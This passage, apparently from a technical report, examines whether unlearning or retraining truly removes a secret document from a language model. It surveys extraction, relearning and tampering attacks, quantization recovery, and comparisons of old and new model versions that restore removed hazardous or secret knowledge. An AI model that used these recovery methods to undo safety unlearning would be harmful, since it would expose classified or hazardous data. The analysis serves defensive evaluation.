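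A model can even learn a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one. Afterwards, a model could identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer other questions about it, although no single document contained enough information to do so. Such inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. Wei and colleagues report a related effect, in which even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed personal characteristics of the people in them.

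Searching a model's answers for sentences from a classified report can miss what the model has learned, especially when the secret arises from combining unclassified items. Suppose many public notices each mention a few hours when pilots near the northern station lost radar coverage. A model might learn the monthly schedule of these outages from the notices without ever training on the Secret report, and could then reveal the schedule without repeating any of the report's sentences.

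### What successful and failed attempts prove

Researchers disagree about how much a successful extraction proves. Morris and colleagues argue that a model can produce a training passage by generalizing rather than memorizing. When they trained models on large, deduplicated text datasets, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) identified 1,000 sequences that a model could complete, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a second model, which could still complete many of the sequences.

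Cooper and colleagues reply that these studies did not account for near-duplicates, which a model can memorize just as well. Their argument is convincing for the second experiment, since many of the memorized documents were software licenses, which appear online in slightly different versions. The argument would also apply to a secret report. If a model produced a distinctive 50-token passage from the report word for word, the best explanation would be that it had trained on some version of it.

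Failed extraction is much weaker evidence, because another method often succeeds. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues found that it sometimes complied with a request it had earlier refused. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. An adversary who already had a few pages of a secret report could likewise have a better chance of getting the rest. Testers can also fail to extract a passage that a membership inference test would identify as training data.

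When testers fail to extract a passage, the result still sets an upper limit on the risk for that passage and the prompt they used. If the passage doesn't appear in 30,000 attempts, they can say with 95 percent confidence that *q*, the chance of it appearing in a single attempt, is below 0.0001. This may not be low enough for a popular service. If *q* is 0.00001 and users make a million similar requests, the passage is almost certain to appear at least once, though users may not recognize it as secret.

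Some memorized text is too improbable to extract by repeated prompting. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have trained on. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in the later book. By this test, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 percent of the book was in passages that the model had at least a 95 percent chance of reproducing exactly within 100,000 attempts. Allowing small errors raised this to 18.7 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of extracting a passage with a probability of 10^−21, someone making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe.

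Users of a hosted chatbot would almost certainly never see such a passage, but someone with stolen or published weights can search for memorized text systematically. Cooper and colleagues developed a search method for nearly exact copies that keeps the 20 or so most promising continuations at each step. It can find some passages that would take thousands of random attempts, using about as much computation as 20 attempts.

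## Whether unlearning removes data or hides it

After unlearning, a model's weights may still hold the Secret report even if every attempt to extract it fails. Supporters of unlearning can accept this as long as recovering the report isn't feasible, so their case depends on how much work recovery takes.

### How a model can hold a fact it never gives

A language model passes text through its layers in order, so a change in a late layer can block information that an early layer supplies. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, created this situation deliberately. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birth dates of invented people, until the model answered 98 percent of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers, which preserved what they had learned, and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy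 on the targeted birthdays fell to 35 percent. After a little retraining on some of those birthdays, the model correctly answered 83 percent of the questions about the others.

Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the weights after training, and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

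where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the radar station's maintenance had started at 0300 instead of 0200. If unlearning fully removed the hour, the finished weights would show no sign of which version of the report the developer had used.

Nobody can calculate whether unlearning has removed information from a large model or only hidden it, so researchers test for leftover information. In a relearning attack, they train the model briefly on related or unrelated text and see whether the lost knowledge returns. They also compress the weights, read the model's internal activations, or rephrase the question. Rephrasing is the easiest test, and it is sometimes enough to recover the information. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work that recovered information about Harry Potter from an unlearned model partly by changing the format of the questions.

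A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Probes, small programs trained to read a fact from a model's activations, find little in models treated with RMU, the method that scrambles activations. Yet people have obtained hazardous information from those models with handwritten prompts.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

A simple relearning attack is flawed because a model that repeats the Secret report after being trained on it may just have learned it again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts in a set, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157.

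"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. It kept only unlearned models that had lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on other questions. For historical dates, general exam questions and hazardous knowledge, all learned in pretraining, a retraining attack restored at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Even RMU strong enough to cut accuracy on retained questions to 25 percent left the forgotten dates largely recoverable.

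Most of the information survived, but the 88 percent figure slightly overstates how much, because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model scored 70 percent, the model would have scored about 62 percent after the attack. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so the attack would have recovered about 81 percent of the original model's advantage over guessing.

The result was different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. RMU again failed, but the recovery rate was below 35 percent for the other two methods. A model that had never trained on the birthdays scored up to 31 percent after the same retraining, so those two methods may have left almost nothing that this attack could recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. They warn that experiments on fine-tuned facts, such as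 those on the TOFU benchmark, can make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretraining data.

### Tampering with the weights

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, then tried to recover that knowledge with 11 attacks. Five attacks searched for effective prompts, and six altered the weights or activations. For five of the methods, the table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly and a score for the quality of the model's conversation. ELM and representation rerouting were best at removing the knowledge while keeping the model useful. TAR was designed to resist tampering.

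| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, one step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. That is far too little training to teach a model biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

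TAR was much more resistant. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, claims that the method's protections survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But in Che and colleagues' tests, the TAR models often had difficulty producing fluent text, so their resistance is of little use.

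Fine-tuning is also a useful test for a model whose weights will stay private. Che and colleagues tested 65 models, and on 64 of them the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. On 60 of them, it did at least as well as a prompt attack by the UK AI Security Institute that most of the researchers had not seen. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what prompts might reveal, although all 65 models came from the same original model.

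### Rounding the weights to 4 bits

Even people who have no interest in the removed data may restore it by accident. Many users compress a model through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The 70-billion-weight model in the worked example takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The basic method rounds every weight in a block to the nearest multiple of a step size:

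step = largest weight in the block / 2^(*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of bits, and the largest weight is the one furthest from zero. Suppose this weight is 0.08 and unlearning has moved another weight in the block from 0.0312 to 0.0317. With 4 bits the step is 0.01, so both values round to 0.03 and the compressed model loses the change. With 8 bits the step is 0.000625, and they round to different numbers.

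*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the news articles and Harry Potter books of the MUSE benchmark. Models unlearned with methods that try to keep the model useful retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83 percent after compression to 4 bits. Two other, more sophisticated rounding methods gave similar results on the news articles. The table shows how closely models reproduced text from the books, on a scale from 0 to 100.

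| Model | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | Not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with predictions on the retain set held steady | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Compression did not help the retrained model reproduce the deleted text, since it had none to recover. The average of 83 percent is still somewhat misleading because it appears to be relative to the original model compressed in the same way. On the news articles, the compressed original scored 34.2 for reproducing text and the compressed retrained model scored 18.5. More than half of the original's score therefore reflected text that a model could guess without training on the articles. The results for the books are better evidence than those for the news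 articles.

This happens because developers make only small changes to the model during unlearning, to avoid damaging it. MUSE's unlearning runs used a learning rate of at most 0.00001, whereas Meta trained its 70-billion-weight Llama 3 with a peak rate of 0.00015. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried larger changes confined to the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. This kept NPO's score for reproducing the books at zero after compression, but the model's score for knowledge of related material fell from 57.0 to 46.1. With gradient difference, the larger changes reduced scores on tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge to almost zero.

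### Neurons that suppress the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models to see what had changed. They estimated each neuron's contribution to an answer as

contribution = activation × slope of the answer's probability

The slope is how fast the answer's probability rises as that neuron's activation rises. A positive contribution makes the answer more likely, and a negative one less likely. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive contributions, but the usual methods mainly increased the negative ones. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" because they counteract the stored knowledge while leaving most of it in place.

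Researchers found further evidence by converting the activations of intermediate layers into predictions and measuring how often these ranked the right answer above a random wrong one. For a model without the knowledge, this should happen about half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, it happened only about 20 percent of the time at some layers. A model can be wrong that consistently only if it still has information about which answer is right.

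Retraining could disable the suppression. Yang and colleagues made a 3-billion-weight Llama model unlearn facts about celebrities, then retrained it on a tenth of those facts. They tested it on the rest, using only questions it had got wrong after unlearning, so each score started at zero. The retrained model answered 68 percent of these questions correctly when the unlearning method was gradient ascent, 53 percent when it was RMU and 18 percent when it was NPO.

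The results for unrelated text are less convincing. After retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions, the same Llama model scored between 14 and 33 percent, depending on the unlearning method. Each question had three options, so random guessing would score about 33 percent. The clearest sign of recovery came from a Qwen model, which scored 64 percent after unlearning by gradient ascent and then retraining on unrelated text.

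As a remedy, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for increasing the negative contributions, which pushes unlearning toward reducing the positive ones. After retraining on 30 percent of the forgotten facts, the Llama model correctly answered 14 percent of the rest and the Qwen model 29 percent, both below the level of guessing. The remedy worked less well on TOFU, where the score on forgotten answers rose from 18 to 38, compared with a rise from 14 to 91 after RMU.

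### Comparison with models that never saw the data

Relearning is a sign of hidden data only if the unlearned model relearns faster than a clean model, one never trained on that data. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used small image classifiers so that retraining a clean model for comparison would be practical. In one test, the data to be forgotten was 500 unusual photographs of airplanes. A model retrained without them recognized just under half of them, and several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model only on the other training photographs. The clean model's accuracy on the 500 airplane photographs barely changed, but the accuracy of some unlearned models rose to nearly 100 percent.

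The methods that failed this test had moved the weights only a short distance from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried to move them further, either by adding random noise to all the weights and repairing the damage or by directly rewarding distance from the original. Both approaches made the models much more resistant, but the most resistant models were also the least accurate on new photographs. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that a language model whose weights have moved far may look robust while the forgotten knowledge is still easy to recover. This can happen when the changes fall on weights that mainly support retained abilities, so smaller changes to the right weights can work better.

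For language models, the best-known comparison is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the data before pretraining. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial training. That is more than 600 times the 16 steps that undid unlearning in Che and colleagues' experiments, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the models and the size of the steps differed. Filtering works here because the knowledge never entered the weights. A developer that has already trained on the report would have to retrain the model to benefit from filtering.

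### Copying the behavior into a partly reset model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can retain knowledge even when it behaves almost exactly like a model that never had it. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions until the two behaved almost identically in both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it.

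But a new model, trained from random starting weights to imitate the clean model's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model did. This kind of training is called distillation, and in this case it copied the visible behavior without the hidden ability. It also worked with an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher, which matters because a developer with a contaminated model has no clean one to imitate.

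Distilling into a completely new model is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO. The developer first applies unlearning, then partly resets the weights:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The constant α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. The developer then repairs the damaged model by training it to imitate the unlearned one. With α at 0, nothing changes, and with both constants at 1, the model starts again from random weights. At the strongest setting, models treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, and UNDO used 60 to 80 percent of the computation that retraining did. These tests used small models that had to unlearn a language or the ability to multiply and divide. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP questions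 about hazardous knowledge.

In the worked example, UNDO would cost $9 million to $12 million, or 60 to 80 percent of the $15 million training run. Retraining from the checkpoint before the first copy of the report would cost about $11 million and produce an exactly clean model, so UNDO would save little or nothing. UNDO would make more sense if the developer had no early checkpoint or could not find every copy of the report. It needed labels on only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, and the new model learns from the unlearned model's predictions, so an overlooked copy should do less harm than in ordinary training. But if the unlearned model still predicts the secret sentences, the new model will learn to predict them too.

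### How long the methods of 2026 hold out

One explanation for NPO's fragility, described in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), is that it leaves the weights at a point where a small change in almost any direction can bring the knowledge back. Training against the most damaging small change reportedly makes NPO as resistant as TAR with much less computation.

Results vary widely among more recent methods. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a small TOFU task, where the next best method scored 0.83, but a short relearning attack still weakens it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) and *RepSelect* (2026) report more resistance. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), which builds removable memorization sinks into the model before training, comes closest to matching a clean model.

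| Source | Relearning attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *BLADE* | One pass over the invented authors in the forget set | Performance dropped |
| *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* | Fine-tuning on the invented authors in the forget set | Knowledge returned more slowly than after gradient ascent or NPO, but the method fell short of retraining |
| *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* | Fine-tuning on up to 60 examples of hazardous biology | 36 percent of questions answered correctly, against 63 percent with NPO alone |
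| *RepSelect* | Ten passes over the attack data | Much less recovery than with older methods. On biology, NPO returned to 0.511, against 0.517 with no unlearning |
| *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* | Fine-tuning on a small amount of Harry Potter text | Relearned at about the same rate as a model that never trained on the books |

The 36 percent score is still above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and an attack using 60 examples is small. No method that repairs a finished model has a published result comparable to 10,000 steps.

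### What TRIAGE says about earlier tests

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, examined how 12 unlearning methods changed the inside of four language models. For each weight, they calculated how sensitive the model's loss on a body of text was to that weight:

sensitivity = average of (slope of the loss)²

They then measured how much the whole set of sensitivities shifted during unlearning, separately for the forget set, for related text that the model should retain, and for general text. Ideally, the shift is largest on the forget set and small elsewhere.

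On the WMDP questions about biology and cyberattacks, only RMU changed an 8-billion-weight Llama model more on the forget set than on related text, and the difference was small, at 7.1 percent against 6.0 percent. Four methods, including NPO, looked selective in ordinary tests but changed the model more on the related text. Another four, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, damaged it everywhere. Three barely changed it.

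These groups also responded differently to relearning. For the five methods that changed the model without ruining it, relearning restored between 6 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects. For gradient ascent and gradient difference, it restored at most about one point, but those models had also lost much of their general ability, and a broken model relearns slowly whether or not it still holds the data. Earlier reports of resistance are therefore weak evidence of removal unless they also show that the model remained useful, as Che and colleagues' results for TAR illustrate.

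TRIAGE also casts doubt on what two common benchmarks measure. On TOFU and MUSE's news articles, most methods caused almost no internal change. Removing a small set of fine-tuned examples may not require much change, but the result could also mean that a method failed. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore advise judging such cases by the model's behavior. They acknowledge that their measure cannot prove removal, because suppression may also shift sensitivity.

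### From hazardous knowledge to one document

Most of the experiments above test whether unlearning can remove a whole subject, which thousands of papers and web pages may cover. The model in the worked example probably retained little of the Secret report, so unlearning may have almost nothing to remove or hide. A relearning attack would then recover nothing, and the developer would not know whether unlearning had worked or had never been necessary. To find out, the developer would have to measure how much of the report could be extracted from the model before unlearning.

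If the model did memorize the report, the experiments on individual facts are a better guide than those on biology. Like the radar station's maintenance hours, the historical dates Deeb and Roger used are specific and cannot be worked out from one another. But the dates of major events appear all over the web, so the model had probably stored them much more firmly than it would store an obscure report.

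The test with invented birthdays is closer to what happens when an agency fine-tunes a model on a secret file. Gradient difference did well in that test, but on TOFU, which also uses invented facts, Yang and colleagues' relearning attack raised gradient difference's score from 19 to 45. They scored TOFU by word overlap and reported no clean model for comparison, so some of that rise may reflect practice with the style of the answers. RMU failed in both experiments, so repeating the fine-tuning without the file remains the safer choice.

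Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment with photographs is in one respect the closest match to removing classified data, because the researchers aimed to remove particular examples and had a clean model for comparison. The pictures the classifiers recovered were the unusual ones, and a classified report contains unusual details such as code names. However, the classifiers had trained on each picture 300 times, and nobody has shown that a large language model would likewise recover a document it saw only three times.

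### What an outsider could recover without the report

Many of the attackers in these experiments had help that a foreign intelligence service might lack. Deeb and Roger gave theirs four-fifths of the forgotten facts, and Yang and colleagues gave theirs 10 or 30 percent. An adversary with a few leaked pages or last year's edition of the report could attempt something similar, though it wouldn't need the model if it had the whole report.

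The researchers also knew the correct answers, so they could pick out the most successful results. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and reported the one that recovered the most facts, and Yang and colleagues reported the highest score during each attack. Someone who doesn't know the maintenance schedule cannot tell which setting has recovered it and which has produced a plausible invention. The published recovery rates are therefore closer to a worst case than to what an outsider should expect, although an outsider could still run several attacks and check whether they produce the same hours.

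Other recovery methods, such as compressing the weights to 4 bits or fine-tuning them on ordinary text, require access to the weights but no knowledge of the report. Unlearning may even help reveal the secret. An adversary with the weights can calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the 15,456 possible maintenance schedules. If unlearning has pushed the true schedule's probability far below the others, the adversary can pick it out. In some layers, Yang and colleagues found the right answer only 20 percent of the time, which suggests that this could work, but nobody appears to have tested it on a secret document.

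These attacks require access to the weights or to a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. A user of an ordinary hosted chatbot can only try different prompts. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack raised accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the unlearning method, and some of those attacks used the weights to find the prompts. If the developer keeps the weights private, offers no fine-tuning and tests the exact compressed version it serves, unlearning may protect the report reasonably well until someone steals or publishes the weights.

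## What retraining can leave behind

Retraining avoids the main doubt about unlearning, but only if the developer finds every form of the Secret report in the training data, including any text that the contaminated model generated. Even then, copies of the old model may remain on other people's computers.

### Copies and paraphrases in the training data

*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers searched four common datasets and found up to 19.4 percent exact duplicates and up to 13.6 percent near duplicates. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on deduplicated data, it produced about a tenth as much memorized text.

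These figures measure how common duplicates are, not how many a search misses. The closest thing to an error rate comes from *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), which looked for slightly altered copies in the Pile, a large public training set. Of the sequences that appeared 32 times, one in ten also had more than 32 altered copies. For that tenth, a search for exact matches would miss more than half of the copies. The paper undercounts altered copies because it looked for them only among sequences that also had exact duplicates. *Merlin* (2026) cites the earlier paper's estimate that an altered copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one.

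No published error rates appear to exist for finding translations or summaries of a known document. A translation shares almost no wording with the original, so the developer would need a second model to compare meanings. The training data in the worked example comes to 30 billion passages of 500 tokens each. If the second model wrongly flagged only one in a million, cleared staff would have to read 30,000 harmless passages, which would take about 1,000 hours at two minutes each. The search would also have to run on a Secret network, as would a filter for paraphrases.

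A filter for a whole subject, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used to keep hazardous biology out of pretraining, can work well even if it misses some pages. But a single overlooked summary of the report could contain the radar station's maintenance hours, although a model would probably not retain a summary that appeared only once. Short quotations are easier to find if they keep a distinctive run of words.

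### Synthetic data from the contaminated model

Developers often have one model write training data for the next. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such synthetic data carries traces of the first model's training data. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on movie reviews or news articles, among which they had planted artificial passages called canaries. The model then wrote a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The researchers used only this synthetic text to try to tell which canaries the model had trained on.

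Tests on the synthetic text scored up to 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the news, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These tests looked for canaries, which are records planted in the training data, each repeated 12 times. Testing the model directly gave at least 0.91. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

An ordinary text search would have found almost nothing. In one test with 50-word canaries, an average of 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences appeared somewhere in about 685,000 words of synthetic text, compared with 4.1 when the model had not trained on the canary. Most of the evidence was slight changes in which words appeared next to each other. Very unusual canaries left the weakest traces, since the model was unlikely to produce them when asked for an ordinary review. A code name from the Secret report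 might stay out of synthetic cooking recipes, but synthetic articles about radar would be riskier.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, developed a more sensitive test. They train another model on the synthetic data, so that many faint traces add up in its weights, then check whether it assigns higher probability to the planted canaries than to similar unplanted ones. After an accidental spill there are no planted canaries, so the developer would have to compare the real report with invented ones in the same style. Discarding everything the contaminated model wrote would be simpler, provided the developer recorded which model wrote each text.

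### Smaller models distilled from it

A distilled model, or student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web passages. It memorized 1,955 passages that an ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights did not. A student of that size memorized only 18 of them when it learned from the teacher's probabilities, and 50 when it learned from text the teacher wrote.

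The researchers got that text by prompting the teacher with the first 50 tokens of every passage. The teacher could therefore reproduce memorized passages directly in the student's training data, where a text search would find them. A student should learn less of the report if nobody prompts the contaminated model with its opening. The students also memorized mostly repetitive, easily compressed text, unlike a report full of code names.

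Other studies are less reassuring. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found that student models trained on a teacher's translations memorized more than models of the same size trained on the original data, by 3.4 percent for exact matches and 57 percent on a measure of extraction. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) concluded from membership inference tests that distillation alone gives only limited privacy.

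Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, offer the best evidence that a student can learn specific memorized items it has never seen. They gave random labels to a set of points, so that a small teacher network could learn the labels only by memorizing them. They then trained a student on 60 percent of the points, using the teacher's probabilities for each of three possible labels. The student labeled about half of the remaining points correctly, compared with about 30 percent for a student trained on only the labels. In some other tests students recovered all the memorized data, but only when they had enough of the teacher's probabilities to reproduce its behavior on every possible input, which is unrealistic for a model with 70 billion weights.

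The developer can test its own student models for the report as it would the original model. The safest course for any student distilled from the contaminated model is to distill it again from the clean successor.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Removing every synthetic text about radar may not be enough, because of subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

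Dubiński and colleagues found that more complicated behavior can pass this way too. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on those teachers' number sequences answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Another teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network with 420 weights. A student trained on that teacher's unrelated writing made predictions that explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and 27 percent for a simple linear formula. The student needed the teacher's probabilities to do this, and when trained on the text alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about the network.

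None of this shows that a single memorized fact, such as a maintenance schedule, can pass through unrelated text, and nobody appears to have tested it. The random network is the closest evidence, since the student could not have known or guessed its outputs. But that teacher had gone through 50,000 examples five times, whereas the contaminated model trained on the report three times.

Subliminal learning is strongest between models derived from the same base model. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, a student built on a different base model learned nothing. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect between model families. After training on number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Llama student named cats as its favorite in a few percent of answers, compared with 57 to 80 percent for a Qwen student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning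 Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between different models when the teacher's prompts cover many subjects.

This may matter when the developer chooses how to retrain. A successor that resumes from the checkpoint at step 235,000 shares an ancestor with the contaminated model, while one that starts from new random weights does not. Resuming is cheaper, but it gives the developer more reason to exclude the old model's writing from the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify subliminally acquired traits from the changes in a student's weights, but the method was not designed to identify a document's contents.

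### Comparing the old model with the new one

Even a perfectly retrained model can help expose the removed document if someone also has the original model. The document's removal is one reason the two models differ, so comparing them can provide clues about it.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed this for classifiers, which sort examples into categories. The attacker could query both the original and retrained models and wanted to know whether the developer had removed a particular example. To learn how removal affects predictions, the attacker trained other models on separate data, then retrained them without chosen examples and recorded the changes.

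On a set of income records, ordinary membership inference against the old model scored 0.50, the same as guessing, while comparing the old and new models scored 0.88. For one photograph classifier, the comparison raised the score from 0.63 to 0.88. For a handwritten-digit classifier, it reached only 0.51. Removing several examples at once gave some protection because each was harder to pick out. On one dataset, the score fell from 0.97 when the researchers removed a single example to 0.84 when they removed 10 of 5,000.

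They also tested four defenses. The table shows scores for one of the more vulnerable classifiers.

| Defense | Attack score | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | None |
| Publish only the highest probability | 0.95 | Users lose the other probabilities, for almost no protection |
| Publish only the predicted category | 0.55 | Users lose all the probabilities, which an attacker may be able to estimate anyway |
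| Temperature scaling (making the probabilities less extreme) | 0.64 | Works only on some kinds of model |
| Differential privacy | 0.52 | Less accurate model |

Comparing versions of a model can also expose the data that remains in the training set. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) and *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) both report this risk, although Chen and colleagues found it small, with scores below 0.6.

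Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, went further and recovered removed text from language models. They fine-tuned two small models on several collections of documents, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. The attacker had both versions and usually the first half of each removed passage. To guess each next token, the attacker combined the two models' probabilities:

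score = new probability × (old probability / new probability)^*w*

The constant *w* sets how much the difference between the models counts. Suppose *w* is 2 and the next token is the hour when the radar station's maintenance begins. The old model gives "0300" a probability of 40 percent and the correct "0200" 30 percent, so on its own it would output 0300. The new model also gives 0300 40 percent, but gives 0200 only 5 percent. Combining the models gives 0200 the higher score, 1.8 against 0.4 for 0300.

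The table gives the percentage of removed passages that Wu and colleagues recovered exactly.

| Removed text | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Invented authors | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
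| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

On invented medical records, where the attacker knew only details such as a patient's name and birth date, the rate rose from 14 to 21 percent. The new versions revealed almost nothing on their own, so the retraining had worked. The leak came from the old version, and access to the new one made it worse. The rate rose most when the old model had memorized the text only moderately well.

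Neither defense they tried was practical. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed more than doubled the computation but only slightly reduced the attack's success. Adding enough noise during retraining reduced extraction to about what the attacker could get from the old model alone, but the new model was barely better on the retained material than the model had been before any fine-tuning. Approximate unlearning helped the attacker less than retraining did, mainly because it damaged the new model.

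These experiments closely match the case of an agency that fine-tunes a model on secret files, discovers the mistake and repeats the fine-tuning. They are a weaker guide to cases where the pretraining data contains a few copies of a report. If the developer retrains from scratch with new random weights, the two versions will differ in many ways unrelated to the report, and these differences may hide its effect. Resuming from an earlier checkpoint leaves the versions more alike, which could make them easier to compare. Nobody appears to have tested either case.

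### Copies that nobody can recall

Suppose the developer in the worked example published the model's weights, and people have been downloading them for four months. The developer can still destroy its own checkpoints and backups, but it has to find them all, because an outsider could get the old version if one forgotten backup leaked.

Other people's fine-tuned versions are harder to trace. Each started from the contaminated weights and may still contain whatever those weights contained. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of a document survives such fine-tuning, but Liu and colleagues' experiments with books showed that fine-tuning can make a model output text it had memorized. Many public versions are labeled with the model they came from. The developer could find others by comparing their weights with its own, since fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly.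 A search for identical files would miss these versions and any copies users had compressed.

Neither method affects copies of a model on private computers. Wu and colleagues note that users of open-weight models often save earlier versions, for example to fine-tune them. Takedown requests to hosting sites leave these copies in place, and an adversary needs only one of them.

Retraining can still give the developer a clean successor. New users can adopt it without receiving the report, other companies can fine-tune it safely, and the developer can offer it as a hosted service. As people switch, fewer will run the old model. But retraining doesn't alter the copies people already have.

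Publishing the successor's weights would also let anyone who kept the old ones compare the two. The developer could reduce this risk by offering the successor only as a hosted service that returns text without probabilities. It could also wait for a new generation of models with a different size and vocabulary, which should be harder to compare with the old one, though this too is untested. In the meantime, it should avoid announcing what it removed. Chen and colleagues' attacker already had a particular example to check, and Wu and colleagues' attacker had part of each passage, so a public notice about a radar report would give an adversary a place to start looking.

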